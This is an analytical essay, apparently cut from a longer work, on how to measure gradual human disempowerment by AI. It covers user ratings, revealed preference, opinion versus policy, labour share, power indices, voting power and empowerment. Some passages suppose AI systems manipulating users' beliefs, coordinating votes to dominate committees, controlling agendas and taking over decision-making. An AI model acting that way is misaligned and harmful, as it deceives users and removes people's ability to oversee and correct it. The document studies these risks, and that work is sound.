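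Thumbs-up ratings can detect some kinds of disempowerment, but they fail when AI has altered the beliefs people use to give the rating. Someone who sends an AI-written message to her ex-partner and immediately regrets it knows that something went wrong. But if the AI has persuaded a user that his colleagues are spying on him, he does not know that anything is wrong and may be grateful for the help. Satisfaction surveys would fail in the same way if AI gradually changed what a population believed about its own situation.

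But the ratings don't show that the users were mistaken about their own interests. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A lonely person might approve of a conversation because it comforted him, even if parts of it were bad for him. The researchers also acknowledge that the result may reflect a robust human desire to defer. The ratings are also hard to use for tracking change. The share of flagged conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but one possible reason is that better models made fewer plain errors. Fewer people would then have left ratings about errors, and the personal conversations would have made up more of what remained.

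The classifier applied the researchers' descriptions of each severity level. Facts outside the conversation could at least settle whether a belief is true, such as whether the colleagues are spying, although the classifier saw only the transcript. Values have no comparable check, and the descriptions mostly measure how much the user delegates. A devout man who has thought hard and chosen to defer to religious authority could look much the same as someone who has lost touch with his own values, if both took their questions to Claude. The researchers say that deference is not in itself disempowering. They are open about their own view that each person must discover their values for themselves, which is an attractive ideal but one that many cultures have not shared. It is also awkward that one Anthropic model graded conversations with others, though the researchers have published their prompts,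 so people elsewhere can repeat the exercise with a different model.

### What people buy and use

Economists often prefer to watch what people do rather than ask them what they want. If a shopper could have afforded either of two products and took the first, they infer that she prefers it to the second, and they call this a revealed preference. The method is appealing because people have to give something up when they choose, which they don't have to do when they answer a survey.

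By this standard, AI serves Americans well. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them every day. ChatGPT alone had reached 44%, up from 34% a year earlier. Yet in the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do and are also more pessimistic about it.

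A person can consistently use AI and think it is bad for society. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered by The Pulse of NH, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. Each person decides only whether to use AI herself, and if she stopped, its effect on everyone else would hardly change. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot may reasonably use one too and still wish that no one in the class did.

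Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured such a gap for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). University students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it. But they would pay about $28 on average to have everyone leave, themselves included. Usage data would have shown a popular product that people value at $59 a month, even though its users on average would have preferred a world without it. A measure of alignment based on purchases would be wrong in the same way wherever abstaining leaves people worse off because others use the product.

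Measuring what people want by their purchases also gives more weight to people with more money. A household that spends ten times as much as another counts ten times as much, and if AI-run firms did most of the spending, sales figures would mainly reflect what those firms needed. Heavy use of AI is also weak evidence of who is in control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that everyone might use AI to write all their code without being disempowered in an important sense. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews of the people involved.

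Revealed preference works best when people can easily refuse, and many people can still refuse chatbots. About half of US adults do not use them, and six in ten of those non-users give lack of interest as a major reason. If employers, schools and public offices began to require AI, use would continue to rise, but it would no longer be much evidence of what people want.

### Comparing opinion with policy

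Researchers can compare what the public says it wants with what the government then does. The most famous attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed change in US policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also scored the balance of support and opposition among major interest groups.

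Taken alone, the preferences of average citizens predict policy quite well. Gilens and Page put each predictor on a scale from 0 to 1, and the coefficient for average citizens was 0.64, so moving from the least to the most support went with a 64-point rise in the chance of adoption. But when they entered average citizens, elites and interest groups together, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while elites still had 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. The government adopted a change about 45% of the time when four in five affluent people favoured it, and about 18% of the time when one in five did. In a later reply to their critics, carried by Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page restated their central finding that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

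In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to measure how often middle-income and rich people disagree. The two groups' support for policies correlated at 0.94, and majorities of both were on the same side for 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. Because a regression has few cases for separating the effects of two predictors that are so closely correlated, they looked only at the 185 policies on which the two majorities disagreed.

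| | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 20 | 58 | 78 |
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 107 |

The rich got their way in 98 cases (53%), with 40 adopted and 58 blocked, and the middle in 87 (47%). The difference is not statistically significant. Branham and colleagues conclude that the rich are overrepresented, but not by much.

Win rates can mislead, though, because the US government rejects most proposals whoever supports them. If it had rejected all 185, the middle would have "won" 107, or 58%, without anyone in government listening to it. If it had adopted as many policies as it did but picked them at random, we would expect about 98 wins for the middle and 87 for the rich, the reverse of the actual result. The adoption rates are more informative. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured, and 26%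 of those that only the middle favoured. This difference is still far from enough to show that the middle has no influence.

Peter Enns raised a related objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Suppose 70% of middle-income people and 60% of the rich support one policy, while 40% of middle-income people and 30% of the rich support another. The groups differ by ten points on each policy, but both prefer the first. A government that listened only to the rich would pursue the first policy before the second, which is also the order middle-income people prefer. Enns finds that the policies most popular with one group are typically the most popular with the other, so there is less room for unequal representation than the gaps suggest.

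The two sides share a dataset but partly measure different things, so no additional survey would fully reconcile them. Gilens and Page measure influence by asking whether a change in what average citizens want would change policy. Branham and colleagues ask how often policy matches what people want, which is closer to the definition of alignment that Kulveit and colleagues use. A government that responded only to the rich could match the wishes of the middle very often, even if the middle had no influence, as long as the two groups continued to agree. Davidson might find that good enough, but Kulveit and colleagues would point out that the match depends on an agreement the middle can't enforce.

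The result also depends on whose wants we count. When Branham and colleagues added people at the 10th percentile, the poor did somewhat worse than the other two groups, largely because the middle and the rich blocked policies that the poor favoured.

Pollsters also mostly ask about proposals already under debate, so a policy that nobody powerful has proposed rarely appears in the data. The wording of the questions matters too. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump's resistance to slowing it down seems to contradict these opinions, but most respondents also considered economic growth highly important, and about half said the same of promoting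 innovation. The published answers don't show how much growth they would give up for more control, and officials could claim to be keeping AI under human control under almost any policy.

### Opinion after people have deliberated

People often answer survey questions about things they have hardly thought about. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what they would think if they had considered the issue more carefully. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Researchers can use the later answers as the standard and compare them with the earlier ones or with policy.

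*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports on one of these, America in One Room, which Fishkin and colleagues ran near Dallas in September 2019. A sample of 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but did not attend, which helps separate the effects of the event from those of the week's news.

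Some opinions changed a lot. Before the event, 79% of Republican participants wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before they could apply to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40% did. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

Shifts of 40 points in four days suggest that some ordinary polls are a poor guide to what people would want on reflection, which should worry anyone who compares policy with raw opinion. They could also mean that opinion follows the briefing materials. The organisers chose the materials, the experts and the moderators, and even a fair-minded team can leave out an argument that would have changed the outcome. Participants also bring their existing wants, and while a weekend may correct a mistaken belief about the cost of a policy, it seems unlikely to undo a lifetime of expecting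 little from the government.

Researchers could check part of this fairly cheaply by asking two or three teams with opposing politics to each prepare their own materials and hold their own event with a sample from the same population. If participants reached roughly the same views at each event, the materials would be a less likely explanation for those views, as in Regnault's test of thermometers. If their views differed, the size of the difference would give a rough idea of how much organisers influence considered opinion.

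Even a reliable result would leave a choice between the considered opinions of the 523 participants and the opinions of the rest of the country, which had not deliberated. If Congress had followed the participants on immigration, it would have gone against what most Republican voters still wanted.

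## Indicators of human participation in the economy, culture and the state

Counting what people do is easier than finding out what they want. Government statisticians already publish the share of national income that goes to workers, and researchers could count how many hit songs people write and how many rulings judges draft themselves. According to Kulveit and colleagues, societies serve people largely because they need human participation, so these counts should give early warning that a society is starting to serve people less well.

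*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests metrics for the economy, culture and politics, and recommends similar ones for narrower systems such as research and education. It doesn't say at what level any of these metrics should cause alarm, and it lists finding such thresholds as an open research question.

### Labour's share and AI's share of the economy

The labour share has the longest record of these metrics. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, defines it as the compensation workers receive in a sector divided by the sector's output at current prices. If businesses produce $100 million of output and pay $60 million in wages and benefits, the labour share is 60%.

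US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the labor share in nonfarm businesses fit badly with the steady 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) and 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A year later it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

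The measured labor share depends on the definition. For the third quarter of 2026, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department figure that measures pay and benefits as a share of all national income, including farms and government. Statisticians also have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is wages and how much is profit, and they revise their estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low, so a third-quarter share of 53.0% could be a new record low only if the Bureau had since raised its second-quarter estimate. A change of a few tenths of a point therefore means very little.

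The fall since 2000 is much too large for a data revision to explain, but AI cannot have caused most of it. GDN Online attributes a decline over decades to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Workers' share fell by about eleven points in a generation. To use that fall as a natural experiment and test whether the economy came to serve people worse, we would need an independent measure of how well it served them in 2000 and how well it serves them now.

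The labour share can also stay high while AI does most of the work, because it depends on prices. If AI does 90 of every 100 tasks for $1 each and people do the other 10 for $50 each, people earn $500 out of $590, or about 85%.

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. Most income from AI would currently count as capital income, such as the profits of the company that owns the model. The nearest published series is probably the capital share in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks twelve possible signs of explosive growth driven by AI. The lab reasons that such growth would push capital's share of income towards 100%, and rates the continuing rise as strong evidence. But the rise is a long-running trend, so some of it must have other causes. Seven of the twelve series showed no sign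 of transformation in May 2026, and the lab doesn't consider the overall evidence decisive.

Measuring AI's share of GDP separately would require a rule for valuing what AI does. If a family replaces a tutor who cost $1,000 a year with an AI subscription that costs $200, AI's contribution is $200 if valued at its price and $1,000 if valued at the cost of the work it replaced. GDP falls by $800 unless statisticians recognise that the same lessons have become cheaper. *AI Dark Output*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls value from AI that GDP misses or badly distorts "dark output", and tracks job displacement as one of its visible effects. Valuing AI by its price could keep AI's share of GDP small for the same reason that this method kept labour's share high in the 100-task example.

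### Decisions and spending inside firms

A firm could pay half its income to its staff and still let an AI choose its products, prices and suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. A researcher could sample large decisions from company records, such as purchases over a million dollars, and find out who proposed each one, who could have stopped it, and whether anybody did.

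The results would depend heavily on what counts as making a decision. Suppose a bank's AI ranks 200 loan applications, and an officer approves the top 50 in an afternoon without changing the list. All 50 decisions could be attributed to people based on who signed off, or to AI based on who chose among the applicants. A simple tally would also give a million-dollar order of office furniture the same weight as a merger. *AI for Human Agency*, a pilot research project, starts from the premise that some choices matter far more than others, and explores how to compute the expected value of people's exposure to AI influence across different decisions.

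The amount of unsupervised AI spending is similarly ambiguous. Banks could calculate it from payment records if they marked the payments that AI agents made and noted which ones a person had approved. But a shop owner might give an AI agent $5,000 a month to restock the shelves. Whether that money counts as unsupervised depends on whether supervision requires approving each purchase or only setting a budget.

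Kulveit and colleagues give no figures for either metric. In January 2025 they judged that people still guided most economic activity and had delegated only a few choices to automated systems, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation.

### What people watch and whom they confide in

One proposed indicator for culture is how much widely consumed content is made by people and how much by AI. Counting only widely consumed content can change the result considerably. If AI makes 90 of every 100 new songs, but listeners spend 95% of their time on songs by people, AI's share is 90% of releases and 5% of listening. Listening is closer to what shapes a culture, so a researcher might take the thousand most-played songs or most-read articles each month and try to establish whether people or AI made them.

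It is hard to measure how much of a culture people make, because creators may not admit to using AI and many works combine human and AI work. A novelist might plan a book herself, have AI write a draft and then rewrite half of it. Researchers can estimate how much AI text a large collection contains from changes in vocabulary, but they would also need to know how many people read each text. Even an exact count of authors would leave out the systems that recommend content. An AI that chooses which human-made films people come across may affect the culture more than a few popular AI-made films would.

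Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how common and how deep human-AI relationships are. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected AI to provide daily companionship to 15% of US adults by 2030, roughly 2.5 times the level at the time, which implies about 6% in 2025. Depth is harder to define. A lonely man who chats with an AI about football every evening may depend on it less than a woman who asks one twice a year whether to leave her husband. The severity ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are closer to a measure of depth, but they cover only one company's chatbot.

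Another proposal is to test whether advanced AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create new ideologies. Such tests would show what AI could do to a culture, and might give warning before the consumption figures changed.

### Laws, officials and soldiers

For the state, Kulveit and colleagues propose using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for how well people can understand it. A researcher could measure the word count of each new law, the length of its sentences and the number of other laws a reader has to look up. Legislators wrote long, complicated laws well before AI, so only a departure from the existing trend would be informative.

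AI may also weaken the link between how complex a law is and how well people understand it. If a reliable assistant can explain a 900-page act to anyone who asks, people might understand it better than earlier generations understood a 50-page one. But they would also depend on the assistant, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A more direct measure would be to ask a sample of citizens what the law requires of them in particular situations, once with AI help and once without, and track both scores.

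AI's role in courts and policy could be measured by the share of rulings or bills it drafted, if officials had to disclose this. But that measure would not distinguish a minister who asks an AI to polish her own bill from one who asks it what the bill should do. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends tracking what share of each "decisive coalition", a group that can settle a decision when its members agree, consists of people. Under this proposal, drafting a bill matters less than having the power to pass or block it.

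*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. The paper suggests that once the concept is clearer, studies that follow the same systems over time might detect a loss of control before its worst effects occur.

The theory suggests counting how many people would have to cooperate for a government to put down a peaceful protest. A few thousand refusals could stop a crackdown that needs 10,000 police officers, but a government that needs only 200 people to supervise drones can choose them for their loyalty. This number would be direct evidence of whether citizens still have leverage over the state, but governments have obvious reasons to keep it secret.

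Kulveit and colleagues also list the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes as an indicator. This comes closest to what we want to know, but to measure it, researchers have to compare public opinion with policy, which raises the problems that Gilens and Page and their critics disagreed about.

### Taking part without having a say

People can participate in a system without influencing it. Rowers in a slave galley supply all its power but have no say in where it goes. The captain still has to feed them, so participation may limit how badly a system treats people, but it may be a poor measure of how much say they have. A retired woman who votes and owns shares does no paid work, yet she has some influence over the government and the companies.

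The same increase in AI use can either expand people's abilities or displace their influence. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to tell these apart and leave the question open. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish them, and that many people will see high adoption as good news because AI is doing so much valuable work for them.

The post suggests checking whether people can still predict what a system will do. An artist with a brush can usually paint the picture she has in mind. If she prompts an image generator instead, she is more like a curator choosing among pictures someone else made. One commenter compares a piano with software that manipulates sound waves directly. A composer can do far more with the piano than with her voice alone, and she knows what each key will do. The software can in principle produce any sound, but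 it doesn't empower her in the same way. People may therefore lose control even as the range of things they could produce grows.

Some labour market data suggest the distinction matters in practice. The Stanford lab follows employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and April 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 shrank by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed ones. The lab used data from Anthropic to separate automation, in which users hand over a whole task, from augmentation, in which they work on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where more of the AI use was automation, but had no clear relationship with augmentation.

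How people use AI may be a more informative indicator than how much they use it. But other researchers doubt that AI explains the pattern among young workers. The lab's report cites a Danish study that found the same differences by age but no connection with whether a firm encouraged AI use, and another study that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Across all ages, employment still grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed.

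The labels also describe what happens in a conversation, which may differ from what happens to a workforce. Suppose AI makes a firm's ten lawyers twice as productive, but the firm has no more work for them, so it keeps only five. Those five collaborate with AI, so their use counts as augmentation, even though the other five have lost their jobs. Conversely, when a shop owner hands her whole tax return to AI, that counts as automation, although she may lose nothing she wanted to keep.

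*Who's in Charge?* raises the further possibility that teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well. Participation would then remain high, and the people in the teams might all feel more productive, but their collective output would drift away from what they care about.

It may therefore help to split the question, as *AI for Human Agency* does, into oversight (whether people can follow how decisions around them are made), agency (whether they can decide without AI) and impact (whether their decisions affect outcomes). A town council might understand its budget and be able to write one without AI, but have little impact because an AI-run ministry sets its grants. Counting human decisions would not show this, and if regulators set a target for such counts, companies could meet it by adding a human signature. This is an example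 of Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become less reliable when people use them as targets.

### How the weights determine the result

Anyone who wants a single figure for human influence has to decide how much each indicator counts. Suppose labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 40%, while government transfers keep household consumption at 70% of GDP, roughly its level in the United States. We can put both on a common scale by setting their starting values to 100.

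| | Start | Later | Later, if start = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of GDP | 60% | 40% | 67 |
| Household consumption as a share of GDP | 70% | 70% | 100 |
| Index with 80% weight on labour, 20% on consumption | | | 73 |
| Index with 20% weight on labour, 80% on consumption | | | 93 |

People appear to have lost more than a quarter of their economic influence under one set of weights and about 7% under the other. We can't use any observation outside the index to determine which set is right, because the choice depends on a view about why economies serve people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that economies serve people mainly because people's work is necessary, labour should get most of the weight. Someone who agrees with Davidson that people could do well after handing over most decisions might reasonably give more weight to what people can consume.

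The choice of weights also affects comparisons between countries. A second country's labour indicator might fall only to 90 while its consumption indicator falls to 75. With most of the weight on labour, the second country scores 87 and the first scores 73, so the second looks better. With most of the weight on consumption, the second looks worse, scoring 78 against the first country's 93.

Weighting both indicators equally, which gives 83 for the first country, is no more neutral, because it assumes that they matter equally. Statisticians can also derive weights from how indicators moved together in the past. But in that period most households paid for their consumption with their wages, and the transfers in the example break this link between wages and consumption.

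An average can also hide how its parts are related. If households spend all their wages, wages pay for 60 of the 70 points of GDP that go to consumption at the start, but only 40 later. Consumption paid for from other sources triples, from 10 points to 30. Steady consumption counts as a good sign in the index, which does not measure households' growing dependence on the government.

Weights matter less when the indicators move in the same direction. If consumption had also fallen, to 90, the index would have fallen to between 67 and 90 under any weighting. Publishing the separate indicators along with the total would let readers see whether a decline depends on the choice of weights.

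### The AI Power Disparity Index

In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose to measure power more directly, with an index that would track how much power academia, the technology sector, governments and civil society (including the public at large) have over one another. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do.

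For each relationship, the index would describe six things. Suppose a government wants to stop a company from releasing a model without a safety test. The government's bases are the resources it can draw on, such as its legal authority and budget. Its means are the ways it uses those resources, such as passing a law. The scope is the behaviour it can affect, in this case the company's decision to release the untested model, and the degree is how much it changes the probability of that decision. If the chance of an untested release falls from 90% to 30%, the degree is 60 percentage points. The last two are what the government gives up to exert its power and what the company gives up to comply.

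The company also has power over the government, for instance through its expertise and money. The index would record this separately, so four groups have twelve such relationships. Kim and colleagues warn against reducing them to one number, since a group with more resources and a group with better means of using them may not be comparable. They would publish a profile of each group, a set of scores for each relationship, and a written report on what the scores leave out.

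One recommendation is to choose the indicators with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity is meant to stop participants from deferring to more powerful ones. But the experts would come from the groups that the index measures, so the index would still not be independent of those groups.

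The 2025 paper provides a theoretical framework but no scores. This completes only the first of the ten steps that the OECD and the European Commission's research centre recommend for building such an index. Later steps include selecting the data, filling gaps in it, choosing weights and testing how much the results depend on these choices.

Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and the other groups, and that the technology sector is gaining. They infer this from trends such as cheaper hardware and growing private investment. This may well be right, but these trends all concern resources, which are bases of power, and Kim and colleagues also list equating power with resources as a common mistake. To estimate the degree of power, someone would have to work out what the government or the company would have done otherwise.

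The index has a more basic limitation for detecting gradual disempowerment, because it measures power among groups of people and does not include AI systems as actors. If officials, executives, academics and campaigners all came to approve whatever their AI systems recommended, human influence might collapse without any group gaining power over another. The index is better suited to detecting the danger that Davidson and Greenblatt take more seriously, in which some people use AI to gain power over everyone else. It could also miss a change in what people want, because its core definition of power is about getting others to act. Kim and colleagues say they could extend the framework to cover the power to shape preferences.

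### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

A second index would address the broader question. David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that Deger Turan, his co-author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, was trying with others to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Turan is chief executive of Metaculus, a platform where people forecast future events. The index is meant to turn vague claims, such as that people will no longer be able to advocate for their own interests, into something researchers can track over time.

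Duvenaud called this a very hard problem, because one has to define what it means for a group to want something and then work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. He did not give a list of indicators, a formula or any results in the interview. In July 2026, the Metaculus website listed three indexes, covering the spread of AI, readiness for highly capable AI by 2030, and threats to US democracy. None was called the Gradual Disempowerment Index, though the work may have continued under another name or elsewhere.

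Those indexes do show how Metaculus might do this. Each combines forecasts on a set of specific questions, and the one for US democracy uses 40. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* contrasts this with older democracy indexes that rely heavily on expert opinion. A forecast can give earlier warning than a statistic, and forecasters learn from how their questions turn out.

Forecasting questions have to concern something that people can observe, so the forecasts have the same weaknesses as the indicators. For the Metaculus question *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*, from its AI Diffusion community, twelve forecasters gave an estimate of 71.4% for 2029. Even if this is exactly right, we would not know whether those workers use AI to do what they want or merely pass on what it produces. Metaculus has also forecast the effects of automation on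 employment. In the podcast series *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss a possible decline in overall employment by 2035.

Others have started to collect indicators without a formula to combine them. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard of metrics and news about AI's influence on important functions of society. Its stated concern is gradual disempowerment.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that familiar statistics, such as the fraction of people with jobs, might not be the right things to ask about. He and others are training language models only on text from before a certain year, such as 1930, and measuring how much probability the models assign to real headlines from later decades. If a method of getting forecasts from these models works on the past, they can use it with a current model to predict headlines from 2035. This avoids choosing a few indicators in advance, but somebody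 would still have to read the predicted headlines and judge whether they described a society in which people had lost influence.

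## Formal measures of human influence

A mathematical model can have a zero by definition, whereas thermometer makers had to find their fixed points in nature. Once a model specifies who acts, what each of them can do and what happens as a result, we can calculate how much a person's choices change the outcome. If they change nothing, the person's influence is zero. This value is exact only for the model, and calculating it requires assumptions about things that are hard to observe, including what would have happened if people had wanted something else, the assumption that troubled Duvenaud.

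### The chance of casting the deciding vote

The simplest formal measure is voting power, the probability that one member's vote decides the outcome. In a committee of five that decides by majority, a member's vote is decisive only if the other four split two to two. If each of the four is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, they can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and 6 of these are even splits. Each member's voting power is therefore 6/16, or 0.375. The measure ranges from 0, for someone whose vote can never decide the outcome, to 1, for a dictator.

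Suppose two of the five seats go to AI agents that always vote together, perhaps because they are copies of the same model. A human member decides the outcome only if the other two humans both oppose the AI pair, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so her voting power falls to 0.25. The AI pair decides the outcome unless all three humans agree, which gives it 0.75. This loss comes from coordination, since each human would have 0.375 if the two AI agents voted independently. The humans could reverse it by always voting together too, because their three votes are a majority.

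The result depends on the assumption that members vote as if they were tossing coins. If each of the five original members votes yes 90% of the time, the other four split evenly in only about 5% of votes, so each member's voting power falls from 0.375 to about 0.05 under the same rules. Analysts usually keep the coin-toss assumption because they want to describe the rules, not the members' current opinions. But the measure then can't detect a change in how members form their opinions, and each member's voting power would still be 0.375 if all five started copying a chatbot's recommendations.

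Voting power also doesn't measure influence over which options people vote on. Suppose the committee has to choose a site for a clinic. Ten sites would be suitable, but an AI shortlists two, and the five humans vote between them. Each member's voting power is 0.375, the same as if the committee had drawn up the shortlist itself. Yet if all five would have preferred one of the other eight sites, they cannot choose it. The mathematics of group decisions often has this gap. The philosopher Christian List writes in *Social Choice Theory* that one of the field's central questions is how a group can choose an outcome "from a given set of options".

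### Decisive coalitions

The RAND model by the mathematician Alvin Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux covers the choice of options as well as the votes. It describes power in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it could no longer do so after losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

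The table applies these ideas to the committee of five, as AI agents that always vote together take over more of its seats.

| AI seats | Each human's voting power | Voting power of the AI agents together | Minimal decisive coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | none | Any three humans |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Any three humans, or the AI and any two humans |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | All three humans, or the AI pair and any one human |
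| 3 | 0 | 1 | The three AI agents alone |

Each replacement removes one human seat, but people's voting power stays the same at first and then collapses. Counting only seats would show a steady decline and could hide the fact that the last replacement mattered much more than the first. Voting power, in turn, doesn't show which coalitions can pass a motion. With two AI seats, the humans can still pass one without the AI agents, but only if they are unanimous, while the AI agents need just one human vote.

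Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce human influence. In AI enfranchisement, shown in the table, AI systems become members of the groups that decide. In human disenfranchisement, automation removes people from the decision, yet this can increase the voting power of those who remain. If the committee drops two of its five human members without replacing them, the voting power of each remaining member rises from 0.375 to 0.5, because each has the deciding vote whenever the other two disagree. The loss appears only if we still count the two who left, since the average over the original five is then 0.3.

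The third way is agenda control, in which the AI has no vote but shapes the options that people see, as with the clinic. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. We can represent it with coalitions if we treat the shortlist as part of the decision. The five members are then decisive for only two of the ten sites, even when they are unanimous. But to do this, the analyst needs a list of all ten sites, and if she also relies on AI to find out what is possible, her list may have the same gaps. RAND also proposes more practical monitoring, such as tracking how often people override AI recommendations.

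The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, as in the bottom row of the table. Whether AI is in charge depends on who is in that coalition, since a club that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, which contains all its members. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from the end state because they think it may be irreversible. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux argues that the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, that people might no longer have the skills to take it, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly. These claims are plausible, but they don't follow from the mathematics. The last two could also apply long before the end state, in which case the distance from it would overstate how much time was left.

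According to RAND, the metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. They fit committees, courts and legislatures best, because these bodies make identifiable decisions by known rules. Markets are harder to model because no coalition decides the price of bread, for example, with or without AI. An analyst would first have to divide the market into decisions that someone makes, such as a supermarket's choice of suppliers. Even then, influence over the market as a whole might not appear in any of those decisions.

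### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that requires no votes and no written rules. They called it empowerment. The idea is to treat the world as a communication channel, in which a person's actions are the signal and the state of the world afterwards is what arrives. In its simplest form, for a single action, the formula is

E = max I(A; S′)

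Here A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, meaning how much seeing the state reduces someone's uncertainty about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions at random. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity and measure it in bits.

Suppose a woman enters a lift with four buttons, each of which takes her to a different floor. If she presses one at random, somebody who can't see her hand has 2 bits of uncertainty about which one she pressed. The floor where the doors open removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons led to the same floor, she could reach only three floors, and her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the lift always went to the second floor, it would be zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*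 (2026) explains that, in general, perfect control over N distinguishable states is worth log₂ N bits and no control is worth zero.

Bits can also express what voting power left out about the clinic. Choosing one of ten sites is worth about 3.3 bits to the committee as a whole, and choosing one of two is worth 1 bit.

Empowerment measures what someone could do, whether or not she does it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, emphasizes that it considers only the potential flow of information. A citizen who stays at home on election day therefore has as much empowerment as if she had voted, which seems reasonable for a measure of influence. It is harder to accept that an agent's influence counts only if the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes. If a citizen's letter changed a minister's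 mind but she had no way of finding out, it would add nothing to her score. The same paper calls channel capacity, the quantity that defines empowerment, notoriously hard to compute, so researchers often use approximations even for simple robots.

In a society, each person's influence depends partly on what others do. The formula for one agent's empowerment does not extend directly to interacting agents, according to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). If two people share a lift, each controls it only as long as the other leaves the buttons alone, and adding their scores would count the same lift twice. Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another's. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a preprint in which an AI assistant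 that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of randomly generated environments.

### Buttons without labels

If the lift's buttons had no labels, the woman's empowerment would still be 2 bits, because each button would still lead to a different floor. But if she wanted to go to the third floor, she would get there only one time in four. Her actions would affect what happens without giving her much ability to get what she wants.

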